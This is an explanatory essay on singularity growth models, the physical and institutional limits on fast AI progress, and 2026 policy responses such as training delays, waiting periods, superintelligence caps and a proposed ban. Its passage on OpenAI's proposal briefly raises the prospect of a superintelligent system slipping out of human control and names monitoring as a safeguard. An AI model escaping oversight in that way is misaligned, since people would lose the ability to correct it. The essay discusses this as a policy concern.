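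Chip plants are the most obvious bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the stock of AI chips can double in about a year, but revenue can also rise because prices go up or existing plants switch to AI chips. If a new plant takes three years to build, an economy that doubles every year will have grown eightfold by the time it opens, so its owners must build for demand that doesn't yet exist. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of chips and robots would barely slow growth. This answers an objection about cost, but late delivery of even a cheap part can still stop production.

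Binder responds to the objection that some jobs will resist automation by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before more workers were needed. As in the weak-link models, this depends on the freed workers moving into the remaining task. He also treats the slow adoption of AI as a delay of a few years at most.

More seriously, nobody has tested the method on growth this fast. Its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel America would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy worked much the same way in both years. An economy that grew a thousandfold in ten years would need different materials, sites and power sources, and the tables record only what firms bought in 2017.

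Some of these shortages look manageable. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Heat is a firmer constraint, because nine doublings of output would bring 6°C of warming if energy use doubled with output and came from nuclear power.

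### Near and distant ceilings

Critics who say that physics forbids a singularity are right that growth cannot become infinite. Output, computing power and stored information must all stay finite, and so must the progress of any feedback loop in which each generation takes at least some minimum time. Defenders reply that growth can transform the world long before it reaches physical limits.

The smooth version of Roodman's hyperbola for world output reaches infinity in 2047. If energy use rose in step with output and came from nuclear power, waste heat would warm the Earth by 6°C once output had grown about 500-fold, which happens on this curve eleven months before the singularity. The heat limit would prevent output from becoming infinite but would barely change the curve before 2046.

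The table shows how many doublings separate present technology from each ceiling. The software figure is a rough estimate by Davidson and colleagues. They assume that the first AI system as capable as a top human expert will take about 10⁵ times as much computing to train as a person uses to learn, and guess that software could become another 10⁷ times as efficient after matching the brain.

| Ceiling | Room above present technology | Doublings |
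|---|---|---|
| 6°C of waste heat from non-solar energy | 500 times | 9 |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | 10⁶ times | 20 |
| Memory with one bit per atom | 10¹¹ times | 37 |
| Efficiency of AI software | 10¹² times | 40 |
| Bekenstein bound | 10²⁹ times | 96 |
| Lloyd's computer | 10³⁵ times | 116 |

Waste heat is the critics' best evidence, because it limits the growth of industry on Earth and fast growth would reach that limit within decades. But it is also the easiest limit to raise, by using sunlight or moving industry off the planet. The limits on computing favour the defenders. Landauer's limit allows computers to be about a million times as efficient as an H100. If all the computers on Earth were that efficient and together warmed it by no more than 1°C, they could do the work of about 2 × 10¹⁸ human brains, or 300 million for every person alive. This assumes that a brain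 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the same as an H100, which is one common estimate.

Fast growth can still reach distant limits soon. If the efficiency of AI software doubled every month, it would reach a limit a trillion times above its starting level in 40 months. An intelligence explosion could therefore be enormous but brief, ending in a plateau. Compression has the most room before its physical limits, but it is least clear how that room could be used, because the last 18 powers of ten in memory exceed what atoms can store.

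### Why a limit on computing is not a limit on knowledge

More computing power does not bring a proportional increase in what people or machines can do. Davidson and colleagues count the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as one step and estimate that each such step has recently required about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power. A trillionfold improvement in software would then add only four more steps.

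Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even Lloyd's computer would hardly help. If the only way to solve a problem with n yes-or-no choices is to try all 2ⁿ combinations, a computer 10³⁵ times as fast could handle only 116 more choices in the same time. Other problems have steps that each depend on the result of the one before, so adding processors doesn't speed those steps up. Slow or expensive experiments also limit progress, which is why Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development.

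Better algorithms can also achieve more than a great deal of extra hardware. The fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, reduces the work for a signal of N points from about N² steps to about N log N. For a million points, that is roughly 50,000 times fewer steps. Sandberg notes that programs now routinely solve useful cases of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Computers at their physical limits could therefore still become more useful as people or machines found better algorithms.

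Knowledge may have a ceiling of its own. If the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, Sandberg suggests, knowledge X might follow

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where K is everything that anyone could know and r is a constant rate. This is an S-curve, steepest when half of K is known. A technological singularity would in that case be the brief period of fastest discovery between ignorance and nearly complete knowledge. Other things that people value might go on growing after it.

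## Social objections from institutions, adoption and choice

Physical limits allow far more growth than the world has ever seen, but people still have to fund, build and permit the machines that would produce it. The growth equations do not represent institutions such as parliaments, hospitals and rival companies. Critics object that the models therefore treat technology as if it developed by itself, regardless of how slowly people adopt it or what they decide about it.

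### Regular trends that nobody planned

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. The equation dA/dt = kA^p seems deterministic in this sense because it has no term for anyone's decisions. Sandberg replies that a trend can be regular even if it results from many separate, partly unpredictable choices. Population models likewise leave out why each couple has children, but they aren't usually called "biologically deterministic" for that reason. He adds that large-scale technological trends have often been stable, though technology might still depart from any simple curve.

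Population also shows the weakness of this reply, because its growth followed a hyperbola only until people chose to have smaller families. AI progress depends on choices too, so extending its curve assumes that companies will keep their present reasons for investing in it.

Vinge came closer to determinism than most. In a 1993 passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is terrified of it. He reasoned that automation's economic and military advantages are so large that banning it in one country only ensures that someone else gets it first. His argument depends on competition rather than on technology having a course of its own, so it fails if the competitors can agree to hold back.

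Kay Hamacher objected that the equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil leave out competition, problems of coordination and the way societies divide up resources. Sandberg describes the simple market model that Hamacher proposed instead:

pₜ₊₁ = D(qₜ)

qₜ₊₁ = S⁻¹(pₜ₊₁)

D gives the price p that buyers will pay when producers offer a quantity q. S⁻¹ gives the quantity that producers make in response to that price. A shortage raises the price, producers make too much, the price collapses and they cut back too far. Depending on the shapes of the two curves, the market may settle down, repeat a cycle or fluctuate chaotically.

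In the chaotic case, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows by half in each round, a 1% mistake about today's market exceeds 50% after ten rounds. Halving the original mistake delays this by less than two rounds. Hamacher found that such limits on prediction became more likely when he adjusted the model to imitate one product replacing another.

His model shows that a process can follow fixed rules at every step and still be impossible to forecast. This is a problem for anyone who derives a date for the singularity from a smooth curve, whether or not they believe in determinism. The model contains no self-improving machines, so it can't show that an intelligence explosion won't happen.

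### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies transform economies, but they reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on separating the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. The product begins to spread when individuals use the editor to write simple apps, and people may later change how they work to take advantage of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. In fields where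 mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind capability, because there are limits to how fast organisations and regulators can change.

Low AI use at work and ordinary American productivity growth fit this account so far. But a technology can spread quickly when what it needs is already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that the web spread rapidly in the 1990s because many homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI has a similar head start, since most office work had moved onto computers before ChatGPT appeared. The world's AI computing capacity has also grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

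Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, argues that companies usually adopt a technology once it passes a threshold of usefulness. Productivity in that line of work then rises fast and soon levels off, as studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines found. Because industries can reach their thresholds at different times, many such jumps can add up to slow diffusion. Suppose the cost of AI work halves every year, and the hardest industries to convert need it to fall a thousand times lower than the easiest do. Each industry might switch within a year, but it would take about ten years for all of them to reach their thresholds. If the cost halved every month, it would take about ten months. Clinical trials, licensing and retraining, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, would not speed up to match.

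An intelligence explosion could begin without this adoption. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading model costs, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead the rest. The inventors at those companies are also the first users, so they can use a new model for research without waiting for customers.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, bases its reply on this. The group expects a self-improvement loop to start within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that present arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. *ai is not normal technology*, a LessWrong forum post, adds that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

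The reply works only if the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, and current evidence doesn't settle whether it is. The loop also depends on outside adoption because customers' payments help to buy the chips. Investors can provide money in advance. Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81 billion in November 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors expect customers eventually, so slow adoption could weaken a loop that needs many years, though it would hardly affect one that needs only months.

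### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that institutions are slow and consider this a danger. In their 2025 article for Forethought, they argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. AI's capacity for research has been growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for it grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If these trends continue past the point where AI and people contribute equally, total research effort will grow about 13-fold in the following year.

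This argument does not require a singularity. If technology normally improved by 2% a year, a century of progress would make it about seven times as good. Achieving the same improvement in a decade would require growth of about 22% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the Moon in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Manhattan Project takes three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

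People would still think, learn and negotiate at their old speed while technology sped up, so history would not simply take the same path in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. An American president's four-year term would cover forty years of technological change. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

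Slow institutions act as a brake when people need their approval to use a technology, but create a danger when people can act without it. A company can't sell a new drug until regulators have approved it, so their pace limits how fast medicine changes. A criminal can use a program that breaks into computers without anyone's approval. Most of the uses that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades need approval, while many of the threats that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse come from people who can act without it.

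AI advisers could help officials keep up, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove rules that make these advisers needlessly hard to use. Both still expect human brains and fixed political schedules to slow important decisions.

### What a six-week delay achieves

A society that can't speed up its institutions could slow the technology instead. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend). He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies must slow down enough to handle the risks.

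The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's postponement of training until January will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says it is probably slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic will continue its research in the meantime and can use any better methods it finds once training starts.

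Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how long each waiting period would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI that can do all AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work |
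|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The first milestone comes roughly one waiting period later, and the second nearly two. A waiting period delays progress more than a single postponement because it slows every cycle of the feedback loop. If it covered every improvement, it would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out a finite-time singularity but not extremely fast progress. A 60-day minimum allows up to six generations a year, and if each one doubled the efficiency of AI research, efficiency would rise 64-fold in a year.

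The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might sustain a fast loop by making many small changes.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic's announcement of a training delay means much. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, as a business risk. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although some funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a stock index. The strongest objection is that outsiders can't verify the delay, since a rival is unlikely to slow down in response to a pause it can't confirm.

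### Limits and bans

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day and written with its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the reasoning is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could reliably monitor what its model does.

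OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 predicts as well as someone who had narrowed each next word down to eight equally likely options, so lower values are better. Developers can use perplexity to compare models, but it does not measure how far a model exceeds people, so they would still have to agree on what each value means.

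Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the bill they presented in September 2026, which would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

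The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This is much easier to meet than Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass every person at everything, and some existing systems might already meet it. OpenAI's proposal would allow machines to exceed human performance and regulate only how far they exceed it.

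The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it faced long odds in the Congress of the time. A bill passed by a later Congress would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The day before the bill appeared, Donald Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Trump was using the word for AI in general, but he was clearly rejecting a pause.

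### Competition between companies and between states

The events of 2026 contradict the strongest version of Vinge's argument. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar care. Competition evidently doesn't prevent every pause, but it puts companies that pause for long at a disadvantage. OpenAI gives this as a reason for common standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that such standards would let a cautious company avoid falling behind.

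Amodei hopes that competition can also work in favour of safety. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then often take an interest in it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a leading company, whose progress also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. With so few companies at the front, an agreement would need few signatures, but each company would need a way to check on the others.

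Agreement between states is harder. American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei, so many people assume China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it seems. It puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it.

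Limits on computing power might also reduce AI capability less than expected. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its chips loses only about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could accept such limits and still keep some of its lead.

Even a lead of 14 months would be too short for the slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants. Lifland expects that making the risks very small will take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause American research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as competition allowed. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's plan to slow research, delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power among more companies and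 countries. Semafor's *View* describes the idea of such cooperation between world leaders as a bit like a fairy tale.

### Smith's question about ordinary fast progress

Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would achieve much if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the pace might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also asks whether an explosion would differ much from what is happening anyway, since nobody counts AI's rapid rise in mathematics as an intelligence explosion. He expects AI, at its present rate of progress, to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

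One of the simplest models Sandberg describes comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that machine intelligence could rise steadily and still seem to leap, because the range of human ability is narrow. Suppose an average person scores 20 and the best person scores 22, while machines start at zero and gain one point a year. Machines will seem unimpressive for twenty years, then outdo everyone about two years later. This would look much like an explosion, although progress never accelerated.

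Smith is right that much of the danger and benefit doesn't depend on an explosion, but people would have more time to make decisions if the same progress took three years instead of four months. A regulator that needs a year to write a rule could revise it twice in three years, after seeing what new models did, but would not finish the first draft in four months. A waiting period that every leading developer obeyed would both delay the start of the explosion and lengthen the explosion itself, when people would have the least time to react.
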